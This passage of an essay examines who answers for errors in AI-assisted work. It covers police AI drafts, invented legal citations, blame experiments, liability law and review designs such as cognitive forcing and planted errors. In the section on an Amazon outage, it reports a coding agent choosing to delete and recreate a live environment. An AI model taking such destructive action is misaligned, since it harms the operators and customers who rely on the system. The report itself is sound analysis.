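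Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, has required police departments to keep the first draft of any report written fully or partly with AI for as long as they keep the report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Departments must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage used. The report must say that AI was used and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it and that the facts are true. Supporters wanted the audit trail partly because police narratives too often "become the default truth", as the head of a public defenders' association put it in a California State Senate press release.

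The 2026 guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that lets US departments keep the original AI draft. It is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. The guide also describes a usage report that covers all of a department's officers, which would solve Lafayette's problem. Departments can set drafts to be deleted along with the recordings they came from, but Axon warns against this where reports must be kept longer than recordings.

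A defence lawyer can compare the saved first draft with the final report. If the threatening gesture appears only in the final report, it was added after the AI's first draft. If it is already in the draft, its origin may still be unclear, because officers can now type or dictate notes for Draft One to work into its text. Axon does not store those notes, and the log shows only that the officer provided some. So if nobody mentions the gesture in the recording and the log shows no notes, the AI probably introduced it. If there were notes, the officer may have introduced it, but nobody can check what was in them.

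The California law doesn't clearly close this gap. It requires the first draft and the footage, but doesn't mention an officer's notes or the versions between the first draft and the final report. Because it requires only one draft, a department could comply without keeping a second draft that an officer generated from the same recording. Comparing the two drafts would show whether the AI interpreted the audio consistently.

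Axon can already compare drafts with final reports, and a company document describes assessing the changes between them (Axon, 2025). Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* sets out a plan to use the same kind of comparison to learn each department's preferred style, and to delete the paired texts within six hours. The plan keeps only changes that recur in more than 60 percent of a department's reports, so it would discard the correction of a single false statement.

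### Invented citations in *State v. Smith*

The Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a brief for a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, which it decided on December 4, 2026. According to Newsroom America, the lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them well enough. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court did not determine where the citations came from. It removed them and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

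Anyone who looked up the two cases would have found that they did not exist, but it is still unclear where they came from. The lawyer's denial could be true even if an AI invented the cases, because it concerns who wrote the section. She could have written every sentence herself and still taken the citations from an AI-generated search result, as the Crown prosecutor in England did. She could also have copied them from someone else's work, or made an error that involved no AI.

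Because the error's origin is unknown, the counterfactual question can't be answered either. The brief's version history, the lawyer's search history and the documents she worked from might answer both questions, but no such evidence appears in the published account.

An earlier Nebraska case shows why a denial of AI use can't alone settle whether the person or the AI made an error. In *Prososki v. Regan* (2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a divorce appeal whose brief was full of invented cases and quotations. *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (News Channel Nebraska, 2026) reports 57 errors in 63 citations. The husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed copying from a legal database without checking, along with a cracked laptop screen that had left him without a computer for five days. Divorce.law, citing a local television station,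 reports that he later admitted in an affidavit to drafting the brief with an AI tool.

His reversal isn't evidence against the lawyer in *Smith*. The two briefs also contain different errors. Copying mistakes can't plausibly explain dozens of invented quotations, but two false citations could more easily have other explanations.

Axis Intelligence, a company that tracks AI failures, nevertheless included *Smith* in a list of 48 incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. Its own rules exclude judgments that do not establish where false citations came from. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial, so a reader could have checked that detail against the judgment and still misunderstood what the court decided.

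### Measuring the reviewer's influence

Some researchers have tried to calculate how much of an outcome is due to the person. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, do this with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. If Y is everything the automation produces and Z is the final outcome, the person's responsibility is

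responsibility = H(Z given Y) / H(Z).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the automation's output is known. In the model, only the person can account for that uncertainty.

Suppose an AI recommends paying or refusing members' refund requests, half of them each way, and a reviewer makes the final decision. If the reviewer reverses recommendations of both kinds equally often, half the requests still end in payment, so H(Z) is 1. A reviewer who reverses one recommendation in ten leaves an uncertainty of

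−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − (0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.47.

| What the reviewer does | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0% |
| Reverses 1 in 100 | 8% |
| Reverses 1 in 10 | 47% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% |

A reviewer who accepts every recommendation scores zero because the decision always matches the recommendation and would be the same without the reviewer. Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons that select targets automatically but need some human involvement. They conclude that a person's share of the responsibility is often low even when the person has important functions, so a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading. Employers could calculate a similar score from a log of recommendations and decisions, without knowing who wrote each line.

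As the coin toss shows, the most obvious problem with the measure is that it ignores whether the person's influence does any good. A reviewer who deliberately reversed every recommendation would score zero, because those decisions are also perfectly predictable.

It also can't distinguish a careless reviewer from a careful one who agrees with the AI. If the AI is always right, a reviewer who investigates every request and independently reaches the correct decision will match it every time and score zero, even though they would have caught an error if the AI had made one. To tell the two apart, an employer would have to see how they respond to a wrong recommendation.

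The formula also attributes the AI's output entirely to the AI. In the billing example, the programmer's instructions shape the agent's code. If the programmer forgets to mention refunds and then approves whatever the agent writes, the formula assigns them no responsibility, although the error began with them.

Douer and Meyer also acknowledge that the score is an average over many decisions, so it can't divide responsibility for a single wrong bill. The calculation assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time and, in its basic form, that the person fully knows what the automation can do. Reviewers learn and tire, and companies replace their models, so a score from last year's log may no longer apply. Douer and Meyer recommend caution in such cases, but think that testing how the score changes under different assumptions can still be informative.

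For single events, they describe an alternative based on whether each party's action made the difference. A party's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before its action became decisive. In the original billing example, either a correct draft or a programmer who caught the fault would have prevented the wrong bill. N is zero for both, so the agent and the programmer each score 1. Suppose instead that three reviewers had voted unanimously to approve the function, and a majority was enough. One other vote would have to change before any reviewer's vote was decisive, so each would score ½. The scores don't add up to 100 percent, so they can't be used to divide damages.

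Both methods concern *causal responsibility*, the effect a person had on the outcome. Douer and Meyer distinguish it from *role responsibility*, the person's assigned duties. By their measure, a reviewer who approves everything has almost no causal responsibility. But if the reviewer's job was to check the work, approving everything is a reason to hold them to account.

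## Who is held responsible

In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel without finding out where the two invented cases in her brief came from. It didn't need to know, because she was responsible for what the brief said. People are often held responsible for errors they didn't cause. An AI can cause an error, but it has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. An employer may have to pay for a mistake it knew nothing about.

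A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

### The signer's duty to check

The usual professional rule is that whoever signs a piece of work must verify it, whatever tool produced it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots, a lawyer who files a document in US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under this rule for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must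 still make sure their filings are accurate.

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds human authors responsible for everything they submit, including any part an AI produced. In health care, traditional legal doctrine also puts liability on the clinician, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the field.

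One advantage of the rule is that an injured client knows whom to complain to. The client doesn't have to work out whether the lawyer, the model or an old brief introduced the error, which is often impossible without good records.

The rule also gives the signer a reason to check. In the earlier invented example, a missed error caused a $1,000 loss, but the reviewer bore only $100 of it. A $5 check was therefore worth only $3.20 to the reviewer, who skipped it. The check becomes worthwhile for the reviewer once a missed error costs them more than about $156. If someone eventually discovers one missed error in ten, a fine of about $560 for each discovered error would raise the reviewer's average loss to that level.

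But this works only if the reviewer can find the errors. A reviewer with too little time or knowledge might find only 10 percent of them instead of 80 percent. Each missed error would then have to cost the reviewer $1,250 before checking was worthwhile, and the reviewer would still miss nine in ten. Fines also have little effect on people who believe they have already checked properly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who handed over silent defects were highly confident in their work.

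Some reviewers also lack the power to act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. A programmer who notices the refund fault but isn't allowed to delay the release is in that position.

These objections are weak when a lawyer cites an invented case, because any lawyer can look up a case. They are much stronger when an employer expects one person to approve more code in a day than anyone could read.

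### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in that position can function like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to a failure takes the blame for it, despite having had limited power to prevent it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had for weeks put up with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

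Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun to replace them, but those on this plane had not yet been replaced.

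Elish accepts that the people in the control room made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans responsible because society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's or the manager's.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The screen indicated that it had delivered no dose, so the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses. Investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software before the press reported the accidents, and the *New York Times* blamed a computer mistake in a headline.

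The comparison suggests that people are most exposed to blame when they could, in theory, have prevented the harm. Reviewers of AI drafts are nearly always in this position, because the error was in front of them. But not every reviewer is a crumple zone. A lawyer who didn't look up a case, for example, had full control over whether to do so.

### Blame after a crash

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often people blame the human too much. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their colleagues (2020) tested how people assign blame, using invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either driver could be a person or a machine. Participants rated the drivers on a 100-point scale.

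When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other. In the first study the gap was 64 points, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both erred |
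|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2. Short descriptions, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic news articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. News articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The first study also shows that sharing control with a person reduced the machine's blame, which fits Elish's account well. For the same mistake, its blame was rated 68 points when the other driver was also a machine, 57 when a person was supposed to supervise it, and 53 when it was supposed to supervise a person.

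The last study, however, is the best guide to public opinion. Its participants rated the machine at about 66 and the human only 2.6 points higher. It used the same kind of material as the fourth study, so the smaller gap probably reflects who took part. Awad and colleagues emphasize that the human was rated higher in 82 percent of demographic groups, but a 2.6-point difference would matter little to most drivers.

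Equal blame can also be unfair if the person had less chance to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver.

### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

Medical experiments show that blame also depends on what the AI advised. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was 56 percent when no AI was involved, 50 percent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it.

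The AI's involvement slightly helped the radiologist in one version and hurt in the other. Jurors were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. When the AI had missed the bleed and jurors knew what share of the scans it cleared were actually abnormal, only a third sided with the patient.

A second experiment varied the radiologist's routine. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged bleeding on a scan and that the radiologist had missed it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7 percent sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9 percent if the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* calls jurors "almost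 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase from 52.9 to 74.7 percent is about 41 percent.

Both radiologists made the same mistake and did the patient the same harm. The jurors may have seen the second reading as evidence of care or given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion first. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a hospital could reduce its legal risk by adopting the two-reading routine, even if it doesn't help radiologists find more bleeds.

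Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. This caution leads to unnecessary scans and worry for patients.

Tacconelli and colleagues found a milder form of the same pressure in both the US and Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 US adults and 248 German physicians, the groups who would judge such a case in each country.

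| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual (rejected) | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual (accepted) | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 5.31 |

For the same dose and the same harm, US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it. German physicians also gave higher ratings when the AI agreed, though for the standard dose the difference could easily be chance. The US results repeat those of Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

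These findings count against a simple version of the crumple zone, in which the person takes the blame regardless. Following the AI gave doctors some protection from blame even when the patient came to harm. That protection works against the signer rule, which is supposed to make people check for themselves. The evidence is limited because participants read a short description and didn't hear witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded over 40 percent of the people they recruited, for failing attention checks or not finishing. Participants in the jury studies and the dosage study weren't asked how much blame the AI's maker or the hospital deserved.

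### What makers and employers owe

Doctors disagree about whether the makers of AI tools should share the liability. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the makers of "high-risk" AI systems and the employers who use them. These systems include software for screening job applicants. Article 14 requires makers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding the output or stopping the system. Makers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This answers part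 of the case against the signer rule, because an employer can't meet the duty by naming an overseer who has no power to intervene. Awareness of automation bias is less promising, since physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed wrong advice from an AI system.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. A billing function or a law firm's brief would not normally count as high-risk, so the Act leaves most work in this field to ordinary professional and employment rules.

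Product liability covers some of the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker owes the injured person the full amount even if somebody else's carelessness contributed, such as an inattentive reviewer's. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a member whom the billing function overcharged could not claim under it.

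That member would complain to the business, which normally has to answer to outsiders for its employees' mistakes. The business may have to answer for its software too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Employers can also notice problems that a single reviewer can't. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs, developers who watch the system's behaviour over time, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. If an agent leaves refunds out of one function each month, each programmer may see the error only once, and only someone who compares their reports will recognise the pattern.

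### The outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused at least two outages at AWS, its cloud division. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

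Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. An AWS spokesperson told Reuters the disruption was brief. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in the company.

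The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agree that people let it act. Someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent then made a destructive choice. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Any tool or person could have been given too much access, but a human engineer with that access might have chosen a less drastic repair.

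The "user" was an Amazon employee working with Kiro, an Amazon product, so the company was answerable to its customers whether the employee or Kiro was at fault. The distinction mattered more for Kiro's reputation, since Amazon sells AI coding tools to other businesses. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, which treats the problem as organisational rather than as one person's carelessness.

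Amazon used similar language about a later problem on its shopping site, where an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" but accepted that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. By Amazon's own account, the error passed from whoever left the wiki out of date to the AI tool and then to the engineer, so calling it user error singles out the last person in that chain.

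### Credit for work done with AI

Most journals refuse to list an AI as an author because it can't answer for mistakes. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors gives this reason, which implies that whoever takes credit for a paper must also take the blame for its mistakes. This is useful among people because it stops a senior scientist from taking credit for a paper and then disowning it when the results turn out to be false.

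Mathematicians are now arguing about whether the link should hold for AI. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible for errors in an algorithm's proof, and who gets the credit if the proof is correct. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* reports that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, urges mathematicians to disclose their use of AI carefully and advocates "affirming the humanity of authorship". The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether humans, AI or both make the discoveries.

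If credit means an accurate account of who did the work, leaving out an AI that found most of a proof misinforms readers. Journals already list authors who died before publication and so can't answer for the paper. But readers who find a mistake need someone who will respond to it. Even when a computer has checked every step of a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper says.

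A paper could describe what the AI contributed and name a person or company that answers for the whole. The AI would then be credited with its contributions and identified as the cause of its mistakes, even though someone else answers for the paper. If a company credits its model with a proof, it should also attribute the model's mistakes to the model rather than call them user error.

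## Ways to make reviewers look more closely

Holding reviewers responsible for errors gives them a reason to look closely but doesn't help them find the errors. Software makers and employers can also change the review itself. They can delay showing the AI's answer, ask the reviewer a question about it, or plant errors to see whether anyone notices. Researchers have tested some of these designs by counting the errors people missed, and others only by checking whether people behaved differently. A few designs have only been proposed.

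### Cognitive forcing

A billing screen that blocks approval until the programmer types an expected total is an example of cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They argued that people rarely think through each suggestion and instead act on a general opinion of how good the AI is.

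They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove three times out of four. When it was wrong, it had overlooked that ingredient, even though it was visible in the picture. In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

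| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. That is an improvement, but people did far better on the same meals without AI.

Forcing made no significant difference across all the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with forcing. That gap could be chance, but people who question more advice will probably also reject some good advice. If the gap is real, forcing improves decisions overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. People should reject less good advice in work where a check can show whether the AI is right,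 such as testing the billing function with a refund.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If a company offers its customers a choice of designs, they may therefore prefer one that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. On meals where the AI was wrong, those people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11 percent of the time with forcing, up from 2 percent without it. Everyone else went from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is mixed.

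### Questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on 214 people who reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained one planted error each, such as an illogical step in the plan. Before giving feedback, some people answered quiz questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

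People who answered the assumption questions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who considered the what-if questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. According to the abstract, the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but employers need to know whether the questions work better than ordinary review, and the result for that comparison is inconclusive.

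A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite results. The assumption questions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no questions, and people were more accurate on tasks with errors. This analysis may have counted inaccurate answers where the simpler one counted accurate ones. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumption questions. As published, the conflicting analyses make the experiment weak evidence for or against the design.

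Interviews with another 12 people suggest how the questions might help. Many went back to source material they had skipped or barely read. One noticed that the plan assumed information nobody had provided. But GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the assumption questions. A model that leaves refunds out of its plan for a billing function could easily leave them out of its questions about the plan too.

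Researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing in single sessions, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. A reviewer who answers the first question carefully may learn by the hundredth to type anything that lets them continue.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An answer seen early can act as an *anchor*, pulling later judgement towards it. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is meant to prevent this. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they made their own before seeing the AI's recommendation. In their own experiment, however, deciding first did not work significantly better than waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues also did no better when they gave their opinion before the AI gave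 its own.

Time to think may help more before people see an AI's answer than after. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays with access to a language model at different stages. Those who had it from the start saw more valid arguments in its responses and shared more arguments with it, but seemed to do less further thinking. People who lost access partway through had as much time alone as people who started without the model, but did not appear to benefit from that time. The experiment measured the arguments in essays, so it is only indirect evidence about finding errors.

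Reviewers also anchor on their own first judgement. The veterinary radiologists who made a provisional decision rarely changed it when the AI disagreed, which is a problem whenever the AI is right. But seeing an AI's answer later can also make people less attached to their first view. In the essay experiment, people who had enough time and saw the model late seemed to use it to reduce *myside bias*, the habit of arguing only for one's own side.

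Police officers have a further reason to begin their reports without the AI. In *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, written for the civil liberties group ACLU, Stanley (2024) argues that officers should give their account of an incident before they see any video. Later information can change what a person remembers, so an officer who starts from an AI draft may come to remember the draft's version. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account and let software transcribe and tidy it. The recording would also let a court compare the officer's account with the report.

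The main drawback of judging first is that the reviewer has to do some of the work twice. A provisional diagnosis may take a minute, but writing a whole report before reading the AI's version defeats the purpose of having a draft. A quicker method is to write down only what the work must get right. Before opening the billing function, a programmer could list a charge, a cancellation and a refund, with the total each should produce. The code could not then influence which cases the programmer thought of, though a programmer who forgot refunds would still miss the fault.

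### Confidence signals and the nudge trial

Cognitive forcing slows every decision, including the easy ones. A confidence signal is supposed to save effort by showing reviewers which answers most need checking.

Qazi and colleagues used signals of this kind in their 2026 trial of behavioural nudges. The trial involved 72 physicians with training in AI and six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases. The nudges were an accuracy reminder and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Because the trial combined the two, it can't show how much each contributed. A general reminder applies to good and bad advice alike, whereas a colour can direct attention to a particular case but helps only if it is right.

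A signal that marks AI recommendations red when they are likely wrong and green when they are likely right can make review worse if it marks too many errors green. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer without the signal misses 4 of the 10. With the signal, the reviewer checks red recommendations carefully and misses 20 percent of the errors among them, but glances at green ones and misses 90 percent. If the signal marks 8 of the 10 errors red, the reviewer misses an average of 3.4. If it marks only 5 of them red, the reviewer misses an average of 5.5, which is more than without the signal. In this invented example, the signal helps only if it marks more than about 71 percent of the errors red.

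A reviewer who skims a wrong answer because it is marked green makes an error of omission, missing a problem that the automated signal failed to flag. This is most likely if the colour reflects the model's own confidence, because a false answer given with high confidence will be marked green. Researchers who plant errors in a trial can make sure the colours mark them correctly. A product has to flag errors that nobody planted, so the benefit measured in a trial with accurate colours is a best case.

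One version of the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence level whenever it was low. People did not do significantly better with this message than with the explanation alone.

### Seeded errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the image of a real bag. The screener then sees a message saying the threat was a test or, if they cleared the bag, showing what they missed. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, and planted images give screeners something to find. The images may also counter the tendency to miss rare targets, which Evans and colleagues observed in radiologists.

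Planted errors also let an employer estimate a reviewer's miss rate. The table shows how uncertain that estimate is by giving the range of true miss rates reasonably consistent with each result (a 95 percent confidence interval).

| Errors planted | Errors missed | Estimated miss rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 18–45% |
| 400 | 120 | 30% | 26–35% |

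Ten planted errors are therefore too few to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Forty are enough for a rough estimate of how many real errors escape. If m is the miss rate,

escaped errors = real errors found × m / (1 − m).

Suppose the reviewer who missed 12 of the 40 planted errors also found 14 real ones. At the same 30 percent miss rate, the reviewer would have missed about 6 other real errors. Across the plausible range of miss rates, that number could be from about 3 to 12.

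This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, which matters more than the number planted. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed the refund fault 25 percent of the time and the fault in the class schedule 92 percent of the time. If an employer plants errors like the refund fault and reviewers find 14 real errors, the employer will estimate that about 5 escaped. If the real errors are as hard to find as the class schedule fault, about 154 did. The plausible range in the table doesn't include this uncertainty, and planting more errors of the same kind won't reduce it.

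Telling reviewers what they missed might also keep them alert, but perhaps only briefly. In that experiment, the alertness that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after one success.

### The flying squirrel

Police departments that use Draft One, Axon's software for police reports, can set it to insert silly sentences into drafts at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. An officer who submits a report with such a sentence still in it hasn't read it properly. According to Stanley, Axon's chief executive admitted that feedback on the feature was "not-great" and that most agencies said they wouldn't use it.

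A silly sentence tests whether an officer has read the report, but not whether the officer has checked the facts. Anyone can tell that the squirrel doesn't belong there without knowing what happened, but to find out whether a suspect really "made a threatening gesture", the officer has to remember the incident or watch the video. An officer who reads every word without thinking about the facts will remove the squirrel but leave in a false claim about a gesture. Missing the squirrel is therefore strong evidence of carelessness, while catching it is only weak evidence that the officer checked the report.

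An error planted to test whether reviewers check a report has to be plausible, such as describing a green car as blue. But if reviewers miss it, a plausible error does more harm than an absurd one. A lawyer who reads the report will recognize a flying squirrel as a mistake but has no reason to doubt that the car was blue.

Someone has to remove every planted error that a reviewer misses in a document, because the text under review becomes the finished work. Airport screening avoids this problem because the planted gun exists only on the screen and vanishes once the screener responds. Software can keep a list of the planted errors and block approval until each one is gone, but this fails if the reviewer takes the text somewhere else first. Draft One's users, for example, copy their reports into the department's own system. The check can also fail if a reviewer rewrites a planted sentence so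 that the software no longer recognises it.

Removing a planted error may not undo its effects. Suppose the software changes a $60 charge to $80 and the reviewer, trusting the new figure, raises the total by $20 to match. If the software then restores the $60, the total will be $20 too high, and the reviewer's edit will be the only evidence of the cause. The software may also fail to remove some planted errors. If a business plants 500 errors a year, reviewers miss 30 percent of them and the software fails to remove 1 percent of those, planting errors will add one or two errors a year to its finished work.

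### Attention checks for programmers

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested planted errors that take some understanding to notice. Their tool, Clover, suggests one line of code at a time, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The researchers designed it to occasionally suggest a line that doesn't fit what the programmer is doing, such as one that lowers a counter that should go up. They call these suggestions *attention checks*. They gave Clover to 55 students in a programming course at Temple University for a one-hour task, without telling the students about the checks.

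Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the students in the same order. But a student fails a check by accepting the planted line, so the two measures would be correlated to some degree even if no student read the suggestions. For example, a student who rejected every suggestion unread would pass every check.

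A better measure would compare how often each person accepts planted lines with how often they accept ordinary ones. A student who accepts 80 percent of the ordinary lines and 10 percent of the planted ones is telling them apart. A student who accepts 10 percent of both also passes most checks, but shows no sign of telling them apart.

Failing the checks correlated only weakly with how well students' finished programs worked (−0.17). A student who accepts a wrong line can still find it later by running the program. Hutchison and colleagues don't treat the checks as a measure of critical thinking. The checks probably measure how someone uses suggestions better than they measure whether the finished work is sound.

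Employers might look for signs of inattention in ordinary work instead of planting errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a language model that gave them some plausible but false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and did not first try to understand the task. They also sometimes hesitated over false information and then accepted it, so a pause on the screen can mean that someone noticed a problem and let it through.

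### Accountability

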